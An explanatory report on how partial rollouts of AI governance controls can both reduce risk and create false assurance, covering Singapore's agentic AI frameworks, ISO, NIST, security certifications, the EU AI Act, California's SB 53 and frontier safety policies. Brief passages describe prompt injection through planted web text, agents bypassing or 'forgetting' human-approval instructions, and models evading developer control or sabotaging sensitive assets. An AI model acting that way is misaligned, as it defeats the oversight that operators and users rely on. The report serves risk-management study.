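# Whether partial AI governance controls protect or give false assurance

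## What it means to put AI controls in place only in part

AI governance frameworks are lists of measures for keeping AI systems from causing harm. Governments, standards bodies and research groups publish them, and they tend to be long. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 distinct measures from 13 such documents dated 2023 to 2025. One of the 13, the generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, accounts for 203 of the measures.

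Few companies could build 203 measures in a year. A typical company has a limited budget, a handful of security engineers and a launch date, so it either holds the system back until every measure is ready or launches with some of them and leaves the rest for later. The second option is called a partial rollout, and it is severity-first if it begins with the controls for the most severe risks. Under an all-or-nothing rollout, nobody may use the system, or claim compliance, until every required control is in place. The dispute is whether partial rollouts reduce harm or mainly let people believe that somebody has dealt with it.

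### The terms

A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of a harm. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers AI agents, systems in which a language model plans and takes actions with some independence. It identifies access limits, guardrails that check the agent's behaviour, and human approvals as the most relevant controls for agents. An access limit might, for example, let an agent read a customer database but not change it.

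Coverage is the share of systems, access routes or risks that a control applies to. If a company filters dangerous requests in its chat app but not those sent through its programming interface, the filter covers only one of the two routes, however well it works.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. For example, agents that browse the web are exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a page and the model follows it as an instruction. A guardrail trained on past attacks will catch many of these attacks but miss some new ones, and the risk from those it misses is residual risk.

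Assurance means grounds for confidence that controls exist and work, such as a test, an audit or a certificate. In one of IMDA's case studies, City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, worried that an internal agent that answered questions from business data might leak information between departments. The consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in through seven user accounts and tried, over several turns of conversation, to extract data those users had no right to see, such as a hotel's revenue when logged in as a property user. It then compared the answers with what authorised users got. A good result on this test would be a reason to trust the agent's access boundaries, but not its arithmetic.

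False assurance is a belief that risk has fallen further than it has. A firm might write "ask a human before deleting files" into an agent's instructions and then record that human approval is in place. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" such safeguards, and advises enforcing approval in the system itself. A manager who reads the firm's record and concludes that the agent cannot delete files without approval would be wrong.

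### Five ways to be partial

A rollout can cover some risks and not others. The companies that build the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks from those models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the companies work from preset risk categories, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and lack processes for identifying risks outside them.

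AI controls can be partial when a team has recognised a risk but has built only some of the measures against it, or a cheap version of one. *For Governance Teams*, a guide from GovTech Singapore, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services, describes how a small organisation might start without central logging. It can write the model's inputs and outputs to daily files, have its security team read them weekly, and move to a cloud system "when budget allows".

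Controls can also be partial because they cover only some systems or access routes. Stability Solutions, another of IMDA's cases, runs 26 AI agents across almost all its functions and gives them as much company information as it can. When it built an agent for outsiders to talk to, it added guardrails for that agent by curating its dataset and having employees vet incoming messages. Those employees would not vet messages from an attacker who reached the internal agents by another route.

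Controls can also be partial because some are unfinished when a tool is introduced. In October 2025 GovTech gave its own developers two AI coding assistants while it was still building central logging and a scheme for connecting the assistants to outside tools. In the meantime, it kept those connections switched off and confined the assistants to systems that were not critical infrastructure. Restricting use until the controls are ready is a much stronger arrangement than launching without restrictions and adding the controls afterwards.

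Finally, a rollout can be partial because only some organisations adopt the controls. Among the developers covered in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Meta committed to scanning for novel risks after deployment. This also happens within a supply chain when a careful company buys an agent from a vendor whose data handling it cannot inspect.

Real programmes mix these forms of partial implementation, and a statement like "we have implemented 80% of the framework" doesn't show what is missing. The other 20% could be minor paperwork or every control on the programming interface.

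### Two claims that can both be true

The case for starting with the worst risks depends on a few risks accounting for most of the expected harm (likelihood times severity, added up over all the risks). If they do, controls on those few will remove most of the harm early, provided the controls work. Waiting until controls are ready for every risk would leave people exposed in the meantime.

The case against partial controls is that they can make a programme look complete. When an organisation has a policy, a named officer and several finished controls, boards, customers and regulators may stop asking what is missing. The extreme form is symbolic compliance, in which the organisation adopts the visible form of a requirement without the practice that would reduce harm.

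Partial controls can protect a company and give it false assurance at the same time. Protection depends on whether risk fell, while false assurance depends on whether people underestimate the risk that remains. Suppose an agent would make ten serious errors a year with no controls and makes four with the controls it has, while the board believes it makes one. The controls prevent six errors a year, but the board underestimates the remaining errors by three. A weak programme that everybody knows to be weak gives little protection but no false assurance.

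Whether partial controls reduce risk and whether they give false assurance are separate questions, and a study that gathers evidence on only one cannot settle the other. Incident rates and attack tests help show whether risk fell. Finding out whether people are misled requires comparing what they believe, or what the company tells them, with the test results.

A belief about risk affects the risk itself when somebody acts on it. If the board gives the agent access to the payments system because it expects only one error a year, the number of serious errors may return to ten or more. This isn't inevitable, and how often it happens is an empirical question.

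### Better than what?

Whether a partial rollout of controls helps depends on whether it is compared with the same system with no controls, the same system with full controls, or not using the system.

Partial controls are usually compared with no controls, which is the comparison most favourable to them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that traditional risk management builds in this comparison by separating inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, from residual risk. Most partial programmes will do better than no controls unless they make people reckless. The same programme will usually look worse against full controls, at least once the full set exists. If the full set is a year away, the comparison has to count what happens during that year.

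An organisation can decide task by task not to use an AI system, an option people forget. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company in IMDA's collection, scored every type of internal IT ticket by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves 60% of tickets, such as password resets, by itself, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. Dayos leaves the last 10%, which includes security changes and production deployments, to people rather than relying on partial controls for its most dangerous tasks.

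AI developers often use a different measure, marginal risk, which is how much a model changes risk relative to a chosen baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in total risk, since each release need only be slightly riskier than the last. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this gradual increase a "boiling frog" dynamic. A company can truthfully report a small marginal risk for each release while the absolute level keeps rising.

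### A worked example: 38 risks, 10 of them treated

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC) shows in detail how a team arrives at a partial set of controls. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes its method. A central governance team keeps a register of risks, each tied to a part of the agent (its model, tools, instructions or memory), to the design of the whole system, or to something the agent can do, such as searching the web or running code. The draft register holds 46 risks, with controls numbered up to 88. The framework has worked examples, but its makers say it has not yet been evaluated empirically.

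Every control has one of three levels. An organisation must adopt cardinal controls (Level 0) as they stand. It should adopt standard controls (Level 1) or adapt them meaningfully. Best practice controls (Level 2) are recommendations for high-risk systems. A single risk can have controls at all three levels. For the risk that the language model is not capable enough, the register's controls include comparing several models before deployment and logging all inputs and outputs (both cardinal), requiring human approval for high-impact actions (standard), and reading the developer's published documentation on the model (best practice).

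The levels rank controls, while a separate relevance threshold filters risks. The team scores each risk for impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5, and only risks that reach the organisation's minimum on both require explicit mitigation.

Khoo and colleagues apply this to "Researcher", a hypothetical agent that takes a question, searches the web and writes a report. Based on its capabilities and parts, 38 risks apply. The imaginary company sets its relevance threshold at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 and 5, so it counts as relevant. Ten risks count as relevant in total, and the register lists 17 controls for them, which the team must adopt or adapt.

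The procedure requires no new control for the remaining 28 risks. For each one, the team records a score, a reason and "not relevant".

The paper's appendix scores most of the risks, but it does not fully match the text. It has 28 rows, one risk appears twice, and nine come out as relevant where the text has ten. Two of the risk numbers in the text are missing from the register, probably because they were left over from an earlier draft. The rows still allow a rough check. If impact is multiplied by likelihood in each row and the results are added up, the nine relevant rows account for about three-quarters of the total. The scores are rankings rather than measurements, so this figure is imprecise, but it fits the idea that a minority of risks carries most of the expected harm. Many of the low scores also look right, because Researcher has no privileged actions to abuse and no restricted files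 to leak.

Other low scores depend on protections that the team assumes are already in place. The risk that untrusted text gets into the agent's core instructions scores 1 for likelihood because the system uses delimiters, markers that separate the user's text from the instructions. But delimiters are the register's own cardinal control for that risk. They bring the risk below the threshold, and the worked example then doesn't require anyone to keep them. The example sets aside two other risks in the same way, compromised models because the supplier is trusted and poisoned memory because only the system's owner can write to it. Khoo and colleagues describe the component and design elements as a minimum standard for all systems, which suggests that they want such controls kept, but the example filters those risks along with the rest.

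Some rows rely on the user instead. The appendix treats poisoned memory as less serious because users are expected to check what Researcher writes. A few rows later, it scores bad advice in specialised fields 4 for impact because users are likely to trust what Researcher writes. These assumptions cannot both hold for the same users. IMDA treats automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable before, as a growing problem with capable agents, which suggests the second assumption is safer.

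Requiring a risk to reach the minimum on both scales can also exclude severe risks. Researcher's company would set aside a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3, so its threshold does not put severity first. On GovTech Singapore's scale, an impact of 5 means losses above a million dollars, irreversible harm to people or criminal liability, and a likelihood of 3 means that the risk may occur under certain circumstances. The same guide suggests that cautious organisations, such as hospitals and banks, keep every risk with an impact of 4 or more, however unlikely. Its rule for "aggressive" start-ups keeps every risk with an impact of 5. Oddly, its "moderate" rule has no such exception, so a moderate company could drop a catastrophic risk that an aggressive one would keep. Adding an exception for severe risks would not change Researcher's published scores, since no risk marked "not relevant"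 has an impact above 3, but it would make a large difference for an agent that handles payments or medical records.

An accurate statement could give false assurance. The team builds its controls and reports that all 17 are in place. A reader who does not know the method will think the agent's risks are under control, but the 17 controls address only 10 of the 38 risks. An honest report would give both the number of controls in place and the number of risks they address, along with the conditions on which the other 28 risks scored low.

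The framework does have a step that could catch the problem. After choosing controls, developers must assess the remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* illustrates this step with a fact-checking agent built by GovTech staff. When the team scored 35 risks individually, six passed the threshold. The risk that an early mistake would spread through the later stages did not, with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 2. But when the team reviewed the whole system at the end, it listed "cascading hallucination", which is much the same risk, among its three main residual risks and planned a user feedback mechanism to manage it.

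Scores also go out of date. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* tells teams to keep reassessing both risks and treatments, since new risks may arise and treatments can lose their effect. For Researcher, reassessment is easiest to neglect for the 28 untreated risks. If users were allowed to write to the agent's memory, or a redesign removed the delimiters, a likelihood score of 1 would no longer be accurate, but the report on the 17 controls would still show 17 out of 17.

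## What risk-management standards allow to be left undone

Under Singapore's ARC framework, the hypothetical Researcher team could leave 28 of its 38 risks without new controls if it scored them and wrote down its reasons. Most general risk-management standards similarly have an organisation deal with the largest risks first and keep a record of the rest. Under some stricter security standards, an organisation that lacks even one listed control cannot claim the rating or certificate.

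These rules conflict less than they seem to, because the permissive standards mostly govern which work an organisation does first, while the strict ones govern what it may claim about the work it has done.

### Treat the worst first and record the rest

ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guideline on risk (current edition 2018), lists several ways to treat a risk. An organisation can avoid it by not starting the activity, remove its source, reduce its likelihood or consequences, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it "by informed decision". Doing nothing can therefore be a legitimate treatment, but only if the organisation chooses it deliberately. The treatment plan should give the reasons for the choice, name the people accountable and set out the order and timing of the work. Decision-makers should also know how much risk remains. This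 flexibility allows for the limits on money and staff that make partial rollouts common.

When a company retains a risk, the harm may fall on other people. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice usually means the organisation's own objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 instead define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper does not count risk transfer or acceptance as mitigation, because neither reduces harm. If a recruitment firm insures itself against lawsuits over its screening agent, it has shared its financial risk, but the agent will reject just as many qualified applicants as before.

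ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) applies the same approach to AI, and organisations can be certified against it. Its annex lists 38 controls. A company decides which controls it needs to address its risks, compares them with the annex to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones, and writes a Statement of Applicability justifying what it included and excluded. For example, a firm that only uses other companies' models might exclude a control on acquiring training data. Designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. The process, including risk assessment, internal audit and management review, is compulsory, but the controls vary by company, so two companies can hold the same certificate with quite different safeguards.

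The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It advises organisations to rank risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". The last criterion is realistic, but it could push a severe risk down the list because nobody yet knows how to treat it. However, if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks. NIST also asks organisations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure, and the residual risks to buyers and end users.

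Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the NIST framework for developers of general-purpose models and chose a few steps as high priorities. These include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, identifying foreseeable misuse, attacking the model in tests, tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet, and checking all of this again before each decision to proceed. Most of the steps concern finding risks and making decisions about them. A developer that took only these steps might still have weak safeguards, but it would know better how weak they were. This partial rollout is unusual because the steps it puts first also help prevent false assurance.

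The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes the CIS Controls, a general cybersecurity list that is already prioritised for its users. Version 8.1 (2024) has 153 safeguards, and 56 of them form Implementation Group 1, the minimum for every organisation. Groups 2 and 3 add the rest for organisations with more sensitive data and more specialist staff. Groš (2019), in *A Critical View on CIS Controls*, considers this prioritisation the key difference from other catalogues. With those, an organisation assesses its risks and then chooses controls, whereas CIS has in effect already done the assessment.

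### Treat the set as one unit

The Essential Eight is a list of security strategies from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The strategies are patching applications, patching operating systems, multi-factor authentication, restricting administrator privileges, allowing only approved programs to run, restricting Microsoft Office macros, hardening applications such as browsers, and regular backups. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), last updated in November 2023, has levels from Zero to Three and advises organisations to plan to reach the same level on all eight strategies before moving any of them higher.

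ASD's reason is that the strategies complement each other and cover different threats. Level One is meant to stop attackers who use widely available tools and take the easiest way in, such as an unpatched online service or a stolen or guessed password. Patching closes the first route but not the second, which needs multi-factor authentication. If the attackers get in anyway and delete the data, only backups will help. A company that raises its patching to Level Three but leaves authentication at Zero has strengthened its defences against sophisticated attackers on one route, while an amateur can still use the other.

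According to the Western Australian Government's *Essential Eight Assessment Process Guide 2022*, an organisation cannot claim that a system has reached its target level if even one strategy is not implemented.

Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme, has a similar rule for a smaller set of requirements. The National Cyber Security Centre's current requirements, *Cyber Essentials* (NCSC, 2026), cover five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection. An applicant must meet every requirement that applies within the scope it has chosen, so good firewalls cannot make up for late updates.

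The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that store, process or transmit card data. The current version, 4.0.1, has twelve main requirements and many sub-requirements, and a company is compliant only if it meets every one that applies to it. This suits the banks that handle card payments, because they deal with far more merchants than they could inspect themselves and need "compliant" to mean roughly the same thing for each.

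None of these schemes requires an organisation to do everything at once. ASD tells organisations to work up through the levels. The council that runs PCI DSS publishes a *Prioritized Approach* with six milestones. The first is to stop keeping sensitive authentication data, such as the security code on a card, and to limit how much other card data the company retains. A merchant that has reached this milestone has addressed the most severe risk first and has less data for a thief to steal, but it is still not allowed to call itself compliant.

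An all-or-nothing claim hides protection as well as gaps. According to IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026), 22% of Australian federal entities reached Level Two overall in 2025, up from 15% a year earlier but below the 25% of 2023. An agency with seven strategies at Level Two and one at Level One falls into the other 78%, along with any agency that has done almost nothing. ASD says the share was lower than in 2023 because it tightened the Level Two requirements in November 2023. An ASD official told iTnews that organisations had appeared to be going backwards when their security had not deteriorated (*ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*). Readers of the ratings would then believe that risk is higher than it is, which is the reverse of false assurance.

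### What makes a gap an accepted one

All organisations, including certified ones, have gaps. Across the standards, an accepted gap differs from a hidden one in four ways: someone owns it, the reason for it is written down, the decision to accept it is reviewed by a set date, and the people who rely on the organisation's claims can find out about it.

In an example from the Western Australian guide, an organisation found a low-risk Windows server that it could not patch. It planned to take the server out of service within two months, but still had to apply compensating controls, which are substitute measures that reduce the risk in the meantime. A second organisation with the same server and no plan would start with the same technical weakness, but might have forgotten about its server by the time the first organisation had removed its own.

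A retained risk needs an owner because nobody has a natural reason to raise it until something goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with this by requiring designated managers to accept the residual risk. A written reason also lets people check the decision later. If the Researcher team records that a low score depends on the delimiters, an engineer who removes them can see which score to revise.

The standards are less strict about time limits. ASD asks organisations to monitor exceptions and review them regularly, which is weaker than setting an expiry date because an exception stays in force if its review is late. PCI DSS comes closer to an expiry date, because an assessor has to validate each compensating control again every year.

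PCI DSS allows a substitute control only when a documented technical or business constraint prevents the company from meeting the original requirement. The substitute must match the intent and rigour of that requirement and go beyond what PCI DSS already demands elsewhere, so a company cannot count one control twice. ASD similarly tells assessors to check that compensating controls give equivalent protection.

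The equivalence test would be useful for AI agents. Suppose a company wants human approval before an agent deletes files but has not built the approval step. Removing the agent's permission to delete anything is at least as protective, though less convenient. Reviewing the agent's logs every Friday is not equivalent, because reviewers would discover deletions only after they had happened. A risk register could list either measure as "compensating control in place".

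Disclosure is the weakest of the four in practice. ISO/IEC 42001 does not oblige a company to publish its Statement of Applicability. NIST asks for documentation of the residual risks to buyers and users, but its framework is voluntary. Even under the strict schemes, outsiders may not learn of accepted gaps. An organisation with properly handled exceptions can still receive a given level's rating under the Essential Eight. That is reasonable, since otherwise an agency could lose its rating over one old server, but a customer who sees only "Level Two" will not know about the server and may be falsely assured.

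### What a certificate covers

An assessment's scope is the set of systems it covers. Under Cyber Essentials, the scope should be the organisation's whole IT infrastructure or, "if necessary", a well-defined and separately managed part of it. A firewall or similar network division must separate that part from the rest. The applicant agrees the boundary with the certification body beforehand and must justify any exclusion to the assessor. It cannot exclude cloud services that hold its data, and the scope must include end-user devices. These rules prevent the most obvious evasions, such as certifying one well-maintained server and excluding all staff laptops.

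Risk-management standards still leave room for a buyer to draw the wrong conclusion. For example, a company that sells an AI agent for screening job applications might have its sales and finance staff on one network, while its engineers build and run the agent on the company's own servers on a separate network. The company certifies the office network, meets every requirement and puts the certificate on its website. A hospital's purchasing department sees it and concludes that an assessor has checked the system that will hold its applicants' data. The certificate is accurate, but the assessment didn't include the servers that run the agent.

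Certifying the whole company would solve only part of the problem. Cyber Essentials puts custom-built components of web applications out of scope, so if the company wrote its own portal for uploading applications, the assessment would not cover that code. A contractor's own laptop is also out of scope, although the company remains responsible for confirming that it is configured correctly. None of the five control areas covers how an AI model behaves, so a certified company could run an agent that follows instructions hidden in a CV.

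ISO/IEC 42001 is specific to AI, but the company still sets the boundaries of the management system it wants certified. It might certify the process around an internal chatbot and sell a different product. A buyer would need to check that the scope on the certificate names the product, and then ask for the Statement of Applicability.

The hospital is an invented example, and the rules alone cannot show how often real buyers make this mistake. Buyers do have reason to rely on certificates. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page says that a current certificate lets a business bid for government contracts involving financial or personal data, and that some leading banks use the scheme to check their suppliers. NCSC advises applicants that covering their whole infrastructure gives the best protection and maximises customers' confidence, which encourages them to certify more but does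 not require it.

The depth of the check also varies. The basic certificate relies largely on the applicant's own answers, which the certification body reviews. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* describes a higher tier, Cyber Essentials Plus, that adds an independent technical audit. In the year to March 2025, the scheme issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates, about one Plus for every three basic.

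### The argument over short lists

Groš's main objection to the CIS Controls is that no list can account for an organisation's circumstances. A new head of security should start by finding out what the company has and what threatens it, and a ready-made list makes people more likely to skip that step. CIS warns that its controls are not a one-size-fits-all solution and that users must still understand what is critical to their business. Groš replies that people don't read the fine print. If they followed the warning, they would be doing an ordinary risk assessment, and the controls would not provide the promised shortcut.

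He also describes how a popular list of controls can protect managers better than it protects their systems. Managers who have implemented the same controls as everybody else are less likely to face consequences after a breach, so they have a reason to adopt the list whether or not it works, and little reason to criticise it afterwards.

The argument for short lists is that people get through them. CIS uses the term "fog of more" for the problem that so much security advice is available that organisations become less secure by trying to follow it. Groš doubts that competent professionals have this problem, since telling important advice from unimportant advice is part of their job. He accepts that a list may help companies that cannot afford security staff, but thinks there are few of them. That seems too dismissive, since a dental practice or a small charity has computers worth attacking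 and nobody whose job is to read a catalogue of several hundred controls.

In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) noted that NIST had tried to mark the essential parts of its draft as "foundational", but the label applied to most of the framework's subcategories and so covered several hundred actions. They asked NIST to mark individual actions as core or non-core instead, and to give more prominence to a few, such as deciding in advance which model capabilities would make a developer pause. They also asked NIST to separate actions that any company can take now, such as opening a hotline for complaints, from those that depend on immature technology, such as some ways of watermarking AI-generated content.

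Another suggestion, sorting actions by the developer's maturity, carries more risk. It resembles the CIS implementation groups, which work reasonably well because a small firm with ordinary data is usually a modest target. That link between size and danger doesn't hold for AI. A start-up with ten employees can give a very capable agent access to thousands of customers' bank accounts, and its inexperience would be a poor reason to give it a shorter list of actions.

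The Queensland Government's *Essential Eight guideline* says the state assesses how effective each control is and takes a risk-based approach because of the model's "lack of flexibility". ASD has now moved in that direction too, launching a successor, the ASD Essentials, on 15 October 2026 with separate chapters for office IT, industrial systems and cloud services. It is maintaining both frameworks during the transition, and organisations must keep meeting their existing obligations until regulators tell them otherwise.

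The new framework groups an organisation's functions and assets by similar risk and gives each area its own maturity rating, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026). This should make partial progress visible by distinguishing an agency with one weak area from an agency with eight. It also gives organisations more freedom in how they achieve each outcome, so somebody has to judge whether they have achieved it. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, told the magazine that organisations used to be asked whether they had ticked the box and are now asked whether their security works. He thinks the new question is better but doubts that smaller companies will find people qualified to answer it. The society has an interest in making this claim, since it publishes the magazine and represents the profession that would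 supply those people. The shortage is still plausible, because Australia has just over 400 government-registered security assessors, and they concentrate on government and large businesses.

### What the standards rest on

ASD bases the Essential Eight on its experience gathering threat intelligence, responding to incidents, testing systems by attacking them and helping organisations with the controls. This experience is serious evidence that the eight strategies address real attacks, but it does not show how much harm they prevent.

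Experienced agencies can also disagree about what belongs in a minimum set of controls. Regular backups are one of Australia's eight strategies, and an organisation without them cannot reach Level One. Britain's NCSC highly recommends backups but does not require them for Cyber Essentials. A company without backups could therefore pass in Britain and fail in Australia.

Groš looked for the evidence behind two claims made by promoters of the CIS Controls and found no published data for either. The first was that the US State Department had compared the controls with 3,085 attacks it suffered in 2009 and found "remarkable alignment". The second was that the department had cut "vulnerability-based risk" by more than 88% across 85,000 systems. Groš also found no definition of that risk and no explanation of how anyone had measured it. He was writing about version 7.1, and CIS has revised the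 list since, but his complaint applies to any list whose makers report success without showing the results.

AI standards have a shorter record to draw on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that existing ones, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems, and that the technology is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. The controls listed in these standards are informed proposals about what should help.

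The most useful figure for judging a partial rollout would be how much protection an organisation loses by leaving out one control. ASD's maturity model explains why organisations should advance all eight strategies together, but it doesn't estimate how much worse off they would be with only seven. The UK government cites 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place, but that figure doesn't show how claims would differ with four of the five controls.

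## Laws and company policies that start with the most severe risks

Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 let each organisation decide which risks to treat first. For the most capable AI models, lawmakers and developers have already made much of that decision, mostly choosing the same few risks: weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. This is a sensible place to start if those risks account for most of the severe harm, but if they don't, a developer can follow every rule without reducing most of that harm.

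### The EU AI Act, one tier at a time

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI by how dangerous lawmakers think it is. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. General-purpose models have their own rules. These parts take effect on different dates, several of which changed under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026.

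| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

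The marking dates come from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the high-risk postponement the most consequential change. Companies had worried about the original date because there were too few standards and technical guidelines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. But the Omnibus also added new banned categories, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). ComplexDiscovery notes that the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, kept 2 August 2026 as the start of its full enforcement role.

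The delay is defensible because a recruitment company that has to prove its software accurate before anyone has agreed how to measure accuracy will probably produce documents rather than better software. But the Omnibus does not restrict high-risk systems in the meantime, whereas GovTech Singapore restricted its coding assistants until their controls were ready. Until December 2027, a European employer can go on using screening software that nobody has assessed under the Act, subject only to older laws such as those on data protection and discrimination.

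The extra time will also leave more products exempt after the duties begin, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems for public authorities get a later deadline instead. Until the duties begin, an employer can truthfully tell applicants that its software meets every AI Act duty in force, and few applicants will know that the duties written for hiring software aren't among them.

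### The safety chapter of the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

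Signatories to the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. This makes the chapter broader than most company frameworks, which cover only preset categories. However, the open-ended search is easier to do badly, because finding no other risks doesn't show whether a company searched thoroughly.

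xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only this chapter in July 2025. It rejected the rest, saying that the other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta did not sign any of the code. The Act's transparency and copyright duties still apply to xAI, which must show that it meets them in some other way. But a newspaper reader who sees "xAI has signed the EU code" may not realize that the company signed only one of the three chapters.

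### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares smaller companies the cost. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

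The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore excludes biased hiring at any scale, as well as ten unrelated incidents that each kill 40 people and injure nobody else.

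New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version they agreed on with Hochul relies on publication and reporting.

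Neither state sets a minimum strength for the safeguards, so the protection depends on what each developer writes in its framework. That gives companies some reason to promise less. SB 53 addresses false assurance more directly than most AI laws because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. However, the law can't stop readers from assuming that a framework covers more than it does.

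In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, partly because its focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power. The new law is less demanding and requires the state to review its definitions annually, but his objection to SB 1047 applies to it almost unchanged.

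### Which risks the companies chose

Much of this legislation began as company policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes frontier safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The risks that companies choose to address therefore matter beyond the companies themselves, and the companies haven't all chosen the same ones.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in that revision and left it to other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind, looking at similar models and much the same research, added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

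The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for four capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for existing kinds of weapon and one for new kinds that could do far more damage. The third is sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive assets, and the fourth is the automation of research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. The policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Yet within months, governments' most urgent worry about an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, was its ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to TechTarget, concern over the model prompted a US executive order on early government access to advanced models.

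Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway, so a company can still act when a row is missing. But the missing row left outsiders with no published threshold for judging the decision.

OpenAI's "measurable" criterion is understandable, since a threshold that nobody can test is close to useless. But a risk that is hard to measure can still be large. TechTarget argues that governments also focus first on risks that fit existing security institutions, and leave fairness, job losses and concentrated power for later. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, whose company Trustible sells AI governance software, gave TechTarget the example of a model that resists every attack but still judges job candidates poorly.

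### The 2023 argument over responsible scaling

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic detailed the safeguards only for the nearer levels and left the later ones to be written when it knew more, so the policy was partial in its timing as well as in the subjects it covered.

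Siméon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, sharply criticized Anthropic's RSP in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). Ordinary risk management sets a maximum acceptable probability for a given harm, then shows that the actual risk is lower. The RSP set thresholds for what a model could do but gave no figure for the chance of catastrophe that Anthropic would accept. It also lacked a systematic search for risks that Anthropic's staff had not already thought of. Campos thought the name "responsible scaling" made matters worse because it presents scaling under such a policy to the public as responsible, which still needs to be proven.

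Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to other critics, who wanted AI development to stop immediately. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that simply calling for a pause doesn't specify what would end it, whereas a responsible scaling policy (RSP) specifies both what would trigger a pause and what would allow development to resume. He also argued that companies would accept limits on a dangerous future model more easily than limits on the model they were selling.

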